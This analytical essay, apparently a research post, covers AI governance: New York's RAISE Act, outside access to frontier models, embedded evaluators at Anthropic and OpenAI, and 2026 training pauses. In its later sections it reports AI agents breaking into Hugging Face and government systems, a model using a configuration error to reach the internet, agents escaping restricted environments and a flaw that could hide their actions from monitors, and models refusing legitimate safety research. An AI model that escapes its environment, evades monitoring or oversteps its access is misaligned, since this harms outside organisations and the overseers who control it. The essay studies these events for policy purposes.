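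| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Required when introduced | Not required | Not required |

Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, and companies must report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has happened. They also got a new state office to oversee AI, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They had dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier amendment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

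The revenue test leaves the most worrying gap, because a company that keeps a very capable model for its own research might have almost no revenue. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need to publish a safety plan. The fines are also small. For the smallest company that counts as large, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

Better analysis probably wouldn't have saved the lost provisions, because California's working group had recommended outside audits and neither state's law requires them. Opponents also had money. A network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the same firm and OpenAI's president, ran advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress. The fund had raised more than $125 million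 by February 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the fund had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations do not affect government decisions, and Bores himself had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed changes on March 27, 2026. By late November the state had opened a website where large developers must register, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also started a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, with $55 million in funding.

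Hochul is now considering requiring companies to be able to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Bores left a similar provision out of his bill to give it a better chance. Michael Dickens, who studied AI policy work for the research organization Rethink Priorities, briefly reviewed historical examples and got the impression that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not. If so, the RAISE Act may be valuable beyond its own provisions because it could lead to stronger laws. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for four successive laws at New York's pace.

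### Decisions that can't wait for better AI

Hochul took six months to sign the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. A six-month takeoff could begin and end in that time. Officials would have to use whatever plans they already had, so think tanks would need to do most of their useful work before takeoff.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest case for doing this work now. It comes from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. In that version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to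 decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

People and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of normal change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Concentrating on alignment and leaving everything else to aligned superintelligent AI will work for some problems, but others, such as new weapons, may arrive before that AI does. Some opportunities also close early. For example, two countries might agree to share power while neither knows which will be ahead, but once one is ahead, it would have much less reason to agree. Institutions that take years to build have to be started well before they are needed, and early decisions can set precedents that are hard to undo.

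Preparation can also help a government use advanced AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use such tools. As an example of how a small rule can cause delay, they cite a key American meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine in 2020. It took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the drug regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In a three-month takeoff, 15 days is a sixth of the time available. A think tank could look for rules like this now and draft exceptions to them, which is dull work that no lab is likely to do.

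It is hard to know what to prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges runs from drone swarms to property rights in space, and ends with "unknown unknowns". If early technical research is nearsighted, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued, early policy research must be too. Work on who may make decisions, how quickly, and with whose advice should stay useful in more kinds of crisis than a detailed plan for regulating one kind of weapon, which could prove useless.

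### Planning for an emergency

In an AI emergency, a government would have to find out that something was wrong and have a lawful way to stop it. New York has begun to address the first need by requiring companies, from January, to report a serious incident within 72 hours of knowing or having reason to believe that it happened. But OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack peaked. Even if New York's rule had been in force and had covered the attack, a report could have arrived ten days after the peak. An emergency plan would therefore need sources of warning besides the company, such as cybersecurity agencies, outside evaluators and employees with legal protection.

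New York has done less about the second part. Its new office can receive a report, but the law contains no ban on unsafe models to enforce. The emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's model law are meant for this situation. Dickens suggests a rule that names the warning signs in advance. If one appeared, companies would have to stop training larger systems until they had put particular safeguards in place.

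Writing such a rule takes time, because someone has to choose signs that a company can't easily hide and that won't set off a false alarm that halts the industry. A think tank can do this before a crisis and test the draft by having former officials act one out. It can also include limits that a frightened government drafting its own powers overnight may leave out, such as having an order expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews it.

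A plan is also easier to use if the people who wrote it are still around to explain it. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, wrote in an appeal to donors that the center would have to shut down within 30 days without new money. Its model law would still be available, but congressional staff would lose the people who knew why each clause was there.

### What has changed since January 2025

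Alex Lintz argued in January 2025 that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. People in the field now expected AGI much sooner, Donald Trump was back in office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American labs. Lintz also expected labs to keep more of their best models to themselves, and complained that public debate ignored the risk of catastrophe. He advised heavily discounting any plan that needed several years of work.

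Lintz's view of American politics has mostly held up. He thought a national law like SB 1047 had become less likely, and Congress hasn't passed one. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But the RAISE Act, which Bores introduced two months after Lintz wrote, still became law, so work in the states could still succeed despite the setback in Washington.

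Lintz was also right that the United States couldn't count on a long lead. He put China 3 to 12 months behind, and the gap in the UK institute's later cyber tests fell within that range. He concluded that an international agreement mattered far more than people had thought.

The evidence on timelines is mixed. Lintz noted that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both expected AGI within three years, or by early 2028. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast for the first general AI system has moved later. It was mid-2030 in February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and October 2032 in July 2026, according to Metaculus's list of questions on AGI.

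Lintz was only partly right about access. A reader replied that open models had moved closer to the best ones over the previous year, and that researchers at labs mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside. Open models have stayed close, but even the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the internal model behind most of it. Lintz's advice that laws should cover models before their release still looks good. New York requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

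Lintz's complaint about public debate has aged worst. Britain's prime minister has since raised the subject in Parliament, and the RAISE Act became an issue in a congressional race. Think tanks therefore have a larger audience than Lintz expected, but also better-funded opponents. His claim is most useful as a warning against slow projects that depend on a friendly White House. Even if takeoff started in 2028, a slow one would leave time for a law like New York's.

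### Reports that nobody carries into a bill

Lintz wanted more people to work on communicating with the public and the government. Dickens came to a similar conclusion in a study for Rethink Priorities. According to its summary, the study covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organizations, and few people work on getting policies adopted. By a quick estimate, that work receives less than 10% as much funding as technical and policy research. Dickens also cites Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn profiles to count AI governance researchers and advocates and found three times as many researchers.

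If every doubling of either group did the same amount of good, one more advocate would then be worth three more researchers. The figures only weakly support such an exact ratio. Green-Lowe was running an advocacy group that needed money. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each activity, has no background in policy, and spent three months on the study. Although Rethink Priorities asked for a broad review, he looked closely at only two areas, advocacy about AI risk and the effects of AI on animals. He chose advocacy partly because he already thought it was neglected.

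His argument from timing is better. Ideally, he writes, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years building the field of AI policy and then campaign for whatever they agreed on, but by then it would probably be too late to affect transformative AI. He recommends talking to policymakers and writing legislation now, since a legislature can correct a flawed law later. This is a reasonable bet in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one officials might not have time to fix the flaws, so at least the emergency powers need careful drafting the first time.

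Advocacy can also backfire, and Dickens admits that people he respects think it usually does. He answers that peaceful protests increased public support in the research he reviewed, even though many people expect them to backfire. But protests are a poor guide to private meetings with senators, because a senator may refuse to meet again with someone who was careless the first time.

The research is also unfinished. Dickens thinks more of it would bring diminishing returns, but he also wants someone to work out what it would take to enforce a pause in AI development, which is itself a research project. Think tanks should keep doing this kind of work on questions where a legislator who wanted to act wouldn't know what to put in a bill.

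A think tank that only publishes relies on others to find its report, turn it into legal language and defend it. In New York, legislators received a rewrite in December and had until the 20th to answer it. An adviser who already knew both texts could have told them the same day which lines were worth fighting for, but a new report would have come too late. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so some think tanks will need a partner that can campaign, as the sponsors of SB 53 did. Others could move one researcher in four from writing reports to drafting clauses and briefing officials. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should make that change first, because officials are unlikely to use a plan they have never heard of.

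## Whether outsiders keep access to the strongest models

An evaluator needs access to a model to test it, while a think tank can brief a senator without seeing an unreleased one. Almost any outside group would also work faster with the AI that lab employees use. The discussion under *Model access for third-parties* distinguishes access for testing a model from access for speeding up other research, and outsiders may get only one. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before its release, but that doesn't mean METR's staff could use that version for their other research.

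Someone using a model as a research assistant mainly needs it to be capable and needs enough time with it, while someone studying the model may also want to retrain it, inspect its internals, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues. One commenter considers the two kinds of access about equally important.

### Five causes of a gap

The model access gap is the difference between the models that lab staff can use and those that outsiders can use. The post, from June 2026, gives five possible causes, starting with the one its author expects to matter most:

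- non-release, where the lab never sells its best model, or sells it only to partners such as the military
- delay, where the lab releases a model months after its own staff start using it
- safeguards, where outsiders get a version that refuses requests it would carry out for employees
- cost and rate limits, where outsiders can't run the model as much as employees do
- limits on fine-tuning, where only the lab can train the model further for particular tasks

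The author thinks labs probably won't widely release AI that outdoes human AI researchers until they have superintelligence, and gave roughly a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation almost anyone could buy. A reader asked how companies would keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. The author replied that they might sell existing models to more customers, show investors the new ones in private, or take government money. OpenAI was still putting new models on sale in November, so the reader's point about revenue has held up so far, but we can't tell from those sales how far ahead its unreleased models are.

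The author is less worried about cost. Donors could spend billions of dollars on AI labor during takeoff, and they could protect themselves against rising prices by investing in computing power now. This only works if labs let outsiders buy the best models.

Limits on fine-tuning come last for outsiders who use models, because a model that a lab has trained well for its own research should also be good at most of what they want done. For outsiders who study models, however, fine-tuning is one of the most valuable things a lab can offer, and an experiment could be impossible without it.

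### What a fixed delay costs

Suppose the uplift that insiders get from AI doubles every six months, and outsiders are three months behind. Insiders are then half a doubling ahead and work about 1.4 times as fast. The ratio stays at 1.4 for as long as uplift keeps doubling at that rate. In general, it is

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If uplift doubled every month instead, the same three-month delay would make insiders eight times as fast as outsiders. A fixed delay therefore puts outsiders further behind in a faster takeoff, even if the doubling time stays constant. If AI also speeds up AI research, the doubling time may keep shrinking, and the ratio of insiders' speed to outsiders' would then rise throughout the takeoff.

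*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with software research figures from the AI Futures Project's model. The ratios below follow from those figures. The outsiders' uplift for June 2028 is the author's guess.

| Date in the forecast | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders' uplift, 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
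| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In June 2028, an outside team three months behind would need seven working days to do what an equally good inside team did in five. By May 2029, it would need 20 weeks to do what the inside team did in one.

The author warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders tend to do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research. Applying the Plan C roadmap's exponent of 0.6 for safety research as a rough correction lowers the May 2029 ratios from 20 to about 6 and from 189 to about 23.

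Those figures are still large enough to affect how a nonprofit should spend its money. The author suggests that equal access might be better for outside groups than having ten times as many staff. With the correction, this is true in May 2029 if outsiders are six months behind, but not if they are three months behind. Even then, no nonprofit could hire and train that many people in a few months, so access may be the only practical way to keep up.

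How much the ratio matters also depends on the work. An uplift of 84 would greatly help a team designing devices to verify a treaty, whatever the labs' own uplift was. But an evaluator trying to understand what a lab's newest AI did last week would fall behind, because that AI could produce work much faster than the evaluator's older model could help check it.

### What employees hear first

Lab employees also learn things that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris estimated this advantage by comparing a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn some months later. His median guess was that the job would be as useful as one that showed him 2.5 months ahead. He counted both rumors and published information, but only to the extent that they helped him make AI go well. Lab employees he asked gave similar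 answers.

He reached the figure by considering three kinds of secrets. He thinks the most useful ones are about safety work, such as how labs train a model's character and how their managers react to evidence of misalignment. Early knowledge of what models can do is less useful, because labs now release most models soon after finishing them. But OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for ten months. Technical details of algorithms matter least, partly because people can learn a good deal about how training works from open-weight models.

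Shlegeris didn't calculate the 2.5 months from these parts, and he isn't very sure of the figure. An employee learns mostly about one company, which lowers it. Shlegeris also talks to lab researchers all the time, so an outsider with fewer friends in the industry would gain more from the job.

For now, Shlegeris thinks he learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions. He expects lab employees' advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes labs to release their best models. But the advantage could grow much larger during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. A lab that is confident of its lead has less reason to release anything, and its employees may stop gossiping with outsiders. More would also happen each month. In a three-month takeoff, someone 2.5 months behind would hear nothing about it until the last two weeks.

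The estimate covers only information, so any difference in the models people can use adds to it. Outsiders can learn about a model without being able to use it. For example, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using it, but didn't release the model itself.

### How access tightened in 2026

Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations with critical computer systems to defend. Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, also went to cyber defenders. Most safety researchers had to use Fable instead, a public model with stricter safeguards.

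The June post's author had not seen any safety researchers complain that safeguards were blocking their work, but several did so in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for research on AI control. Someone at Forethought was blocked "reasonably often" while using Fable to review documents and think through strategy. Another person got refusals when working on small experimental models, and stopped using Fable for that work because they worried it might secretly sabotage the requests it accepted.

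Other users had less trouble. One used about two million tokens (chunks of text) for research on small models without a refusal, though they were careful to word their requests neutrally. The complaints come from a few people in the model's early days, and Anthropic may have adjusted the safeguards since. Still, the complaints show that a safeguard can slow down people trying to make AI safer. OpenAI and Anthropic let researchers apply for looser cyber safeguards, but a commenter knew of no such program for safeguards on AI research.

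The government had also become more involved. Commenters said that in 2023 an outsider could get an early version of GPT-4 by messaging someone at OpenAI on Slack. By mid-2026, they thought access to an unreleased model might need government approval. Britain's AISI ran into a similar difficulty that autumn, when the White House objected for 17 days.

These changes make it hard for outside groups to prepare. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners because they ran important systems, and the next requirement seemed to be American citizenship. Before Mythos, the author would have advised outside groups to improve their security, but a nonprofit that had spent a year getting security certificates might have been no closer to getting access.

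### What labs risk by letting outsiders in

Labs do have reason to worry about security. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite the leak as an example of accidental exposure. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some from frontier labs.

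Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access to a model adds to dangers such as theft and tampering. Permission to change the model's internal workings is the riskiest, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission to read those workings makes the model much easier to steal. Asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access overall, though an attacker could still find ways around its safeguards or train a copy on its answers. The researchers based these ratings on expert judgment and call them indicative.

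Labs can reduce these risks and still give outsiders access. They can log what researchers do, issue passwords that expire, and keep the model on secure computers that don't let anyone export it. The LLaMA leak would have been much less likely under those conditions, because the researchers wouldn't have had their own copies.

Outsiders have to protect their own systems too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but a key to an unreleased model that is good at hacking would have been much more valuable to them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can pay for better security, but a professor with a small grant probably can't.

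A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* makes a good case that the added risk from giving outsiders access is manageable. If a lab gives access to only a fifth as many outsiders as employees, most of the people who could leak or lose something still work for the lab. Labs also have to guard against spies and stolen passwords among their own staff, and many of the same defenses would work for outsiders.

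### Partial insiders

A partial insider has some of the access, information or influence of a lab's staff without being employed there. One might be able to run experiments on an unreleased model but know nothing about the lab's plans, while another might know the plans and be able to call the chief executive but have no access to the model. The investigators from METR and Redwood who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack were partial insiders for six days.

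This arrangement suits the labs' security concerns because a lab can give each person access to only what their project requires. Managing so many different permissions takes some effort, but labs already keep some projects secret from most of their own employees.

Outside researchers can improve their chances of getting access by making a small request first. For example, a group with a promising result on an open-weight model could ask a lab to let it repeat the experiment on a closed one. Being the obvious expert on a narrow subject and having a record of keeping confidences also help. Promising not to criticize the lab in exchange for access would be a mistake, since the freedom to criticize is much of what makes an outsider with access more useful than another employee.

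### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is a partial insider who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and processes. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before its release isn't enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and how staff respond to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in development at the time, so a test of the final version would have come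 too late.

Anthropic's program has started. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six evaluators are to stay for four months, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* noted that Apollo hadn't given a start date. The two labs' terms differ considerably.

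| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training records and model versions needed to check agreed claims |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Anything it considers infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable |
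| Conversations with employees | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the withheld categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |

Anthropic gives most outside evaluators less access than it gives METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

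Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess. Its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, falls well short of that. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the lab.

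OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

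Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since employees don't normally need approval to speak to their colleagues.

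Security can justify some of these limits, such as making evaluators work on site and keeping them away from details that would help a competitor copy the lab's models. The approved list is harder to justify on security grounds, because OpenAI has already let the evaluators see source code and unreleased models. Talking to another engineer seems unlikely to be more dangerous than that, and it might reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

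Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

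Apollo's work is narrow in scope partly by its own choice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already recommended that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo will check, for example, OpenAI's claim that its models haven't tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Testing specific claims makes it harder for a lab to answer a damning report by saying that the evaluators looked at the wrong thing, but a danger outside the agreed claims may go unexamined.

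Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an even shorter project, a six-week on-site review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will have more freedom than the others to set its own priorities as it looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

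### Reports to California

A lab can also tell outsiders about its internal models without giving them access. California's SB 53 requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally, according to Shlegeris. Labs can hardly object to these reports on the security grounds they raise against sharing models, because someone who stole a report could learn secrets but would not get the model.

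The reports are less useful to the people who most need the information. A state office can ask questions about what it reads, but an independent researcher may never see the reports. The office has to rely on the company's own account because it can't run tests to check it.

Three months is a reasonable interval between reports in a slow takeoff. In the forecast above, though, a lab's AI would make its software research 84 times as fast when it reported in February 2029, and 1,700 times as fast by its next report in May. A rule that required a new report whenever a lab's internal models passed some level of ability would work better in a fast takeoff, as long as the lab measured them honestly.

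### Access for getting work done

Evaluations and reports do little for the other outsiders, who want to use the best models as research assistants. METR's staff may get some of this help from Anthropic's internal tools, but a university group or think tank has to use models sold to the public, or open-weight models that are further behind.

The security objection is weaker for using models than for studying them. A researcher who wants help with code or a literature review only has to send the model questions, which Hurel and colleagues rate among the safest kinds of access. Labs already take that risk with millions of customers. An unreleased model may be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but a lab could start with a few vetted groups, monitor their accounts and require physical security keys. According to the June post, three to five organizations might account for most of the value.

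Labs may also have commercial reasons to refuse. One person whom Fable turned away suspected that its limits on AI research had more to do with competition than safety. A lab could protect itself from competitors by hiding the model's raw reasoning and forbidding outsiders to train other models on its answers. Neither measure would stop a safety group from doing its work.

Any such agreement should always cover the lab's newest model. Apollo's access at OpenAI is limited to particular models and periods. In a slow takeoff, Apollo could renegotiate each time OpenAI built something better. In a fast one, the model it had permission to examine could be obsolete before the four months were up, and Apollo would need OpenAI's approval to examine the next one just when OpenAI had the most to hide.

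## Whether safety staff can change what their lab does

An embedded evaluator can show that a lab's safeguards are failing, but people at the lab have to fix them. Shlegeris thinks even ten worried employees at a careless company could do a lot. Much of the discussion under his post *Ten people on the inside* is about whether the company would let them.

### What ten people could get done

Estimates of the ten's share of the company's computing power range from 0.3% to 3%. The lowest comes from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who doesn't put much weight on it because he thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

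Shah's bigger objection is that almost any useful safeguard disrupts colleagues' work, because companies build complicated systems under many constraints. Even asking a colleague for information takes their time. Another commenter agrees, saying that engineers tend to get a system barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit worth the risk of breaking it. A defender of the scenario replies that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on AI the company uses internally.

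If Shah is right, the ten need their colleagues' cooperation more than they need chips, and getting it takes time. In a separate discussion, Shah mentions having to decide how much time to spend "networking or otherwise building influence" to get safeguards into production. If each of the ten spent a third of the week on that, the group would have less than seven people's worth of time left for building.

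Safety staff might also not know enough to act. One reader fears that the company will stop information from passing between teams. The safety team then couldn't audit risky projects itself and would have to find someone on each team to do it. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Shah thinks information would flow badly even if the company didn't restrict it, because it does by default in any fast-moving organization of more than a thousand people.

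A persistent employee can often get around ordinary poor communication by asking enough people. That wouldn't work against the secret inner project the same reader describes, which leaders might set up because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power. Such a project becomes practical only when AI can do most of the work, so the ten could have influence for years and lose it just as takeoff began. Their best protection would be to build safeguards into software the inner group also uses, though the group could still switch these off.

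### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team started with far more support than Shlegeris imagines for his ten people. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but was deeply skeptical of the alignment plan.

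Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received the promised computing power. OpenAI had made the promise publicly and a cofounder was in charge of the team, but this wasn't enough to protect the team's budget. OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

One commenter uses this history to argue against the 3% estimate, which might amount to more computing power than OpenAI promised. OpenAI promised 20% of what it had in 2023, and labs have since bought many more chips. If a company's computing power grew tenfold, 3% of the new total would equal 30% of the old one. A careless company seems unlikely to give that much to work it doesn't care about. But the episode also supports Shlegeris's advice to plan for a small budget, because managers have less reason to cancel a safeguard that uses few chips.

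Other safety staff left OpenAI later. One commenter counts about six people who publicly criticized the company's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving, though others dispute how far safety policy was the reason. A former employee says that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant factor, but bad safety policy wasn't. This person thinks it's hard to know which policies a lab should adopt, and that many of the policies safety people push for are mostly for show.

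This former employee most wanted OpenAI to improve its security. About eighteen months later, the company overhauled the security of its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack seems to have prompted a change that employees' concern had not. That doesn't prove managers refused to listen, because the former employee admits never raising specific objections or checking what protections already existed.

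### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic employs many more people who worry about misalignment, so it should be a better place to look for their influence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models are, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

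The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Greenblatt had pointed out that the policy already let Anthropic fall short on precautions if it explained that other developers' precautions were worse. He doubts that ordinary employees can sway high-stakes decisions by pressuring the company's leaders, but he thinks evidence could change their views. He also suspects that people on LessWrong are too pessimistic about those leaders.

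Competition is the most likely reason for the change, since the new condition is about competitors. We can't tell from the policy whether the safety staff opposed the revision, accepted it or wrote it. Some of them may have thought that a pause by one company would achieve little if a less careful one overtook it. But an employee who wants Anthropic to pause when rivals are close can no longer cite a written promise to do so.

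Policies like this can affect other companies too. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) says Anthropic's original policy appears to have influenced similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rivals might also copy the weaker version.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

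| Decision | What stopped | How long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
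| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 came out about seven weeks later | The model had exceeded its instructions in internal tests |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had also gotten into outside systems |

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI paused in August because of the attack and because the company found that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. The finding is some evidence that safety staff have influence, because people at the company had to write the threshold and test the model against it. Outsiders can't tell whether the finding would have led to a pause without the attack.

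OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the pause was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and look for more evidence of alignment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It restarted the large run on August 28 and launched Astra the following week.

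Safety staff may have had more influence over how OpenAI used the pause than over whether it paused. As the company moved projects to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company said it was adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. But a lab that rewrites its rules just as its models reach the limits in them could also loosen those limits, and outsiders will have to compare the versions line by line to see whether it has.

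The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI said it contained the incident. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the company still stopped training its best models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on October 1. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

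Outsiders couldn't check much of this when it mattered. OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until 22 days afterward, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood said a pilot review had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

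OpenAI presented both training pauses as its own decisions, but it was also under government scrutiny. In June one of its agents had gotten into four Australian government systems while researching health spending, and officials there criticized the company for taking almost three months to tell them. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. A company facing that many potential complaints might pause to limit legal and political damage even if its safety staff had said nothing.

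Anthropic's pause has a similar explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that both companies had reported that test versions of their models got into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's safety staff may have designed the pause or pushed for it, but the timing suggests it might not have happened without these incidents.

More than 1,100 lab employees also signed a letter in July 2026. That is over a hundred times as many people as in Shlegeris's scenario, and labs would find it hard to replace them all. But the attack on Hugging Face happened the same month, so the timing of the pauses doesn't show whether they were due to the letter, the attack or both. OpenAI gave the attack as a reason for its August pause and would have had to respond to it even if nobody had signed.

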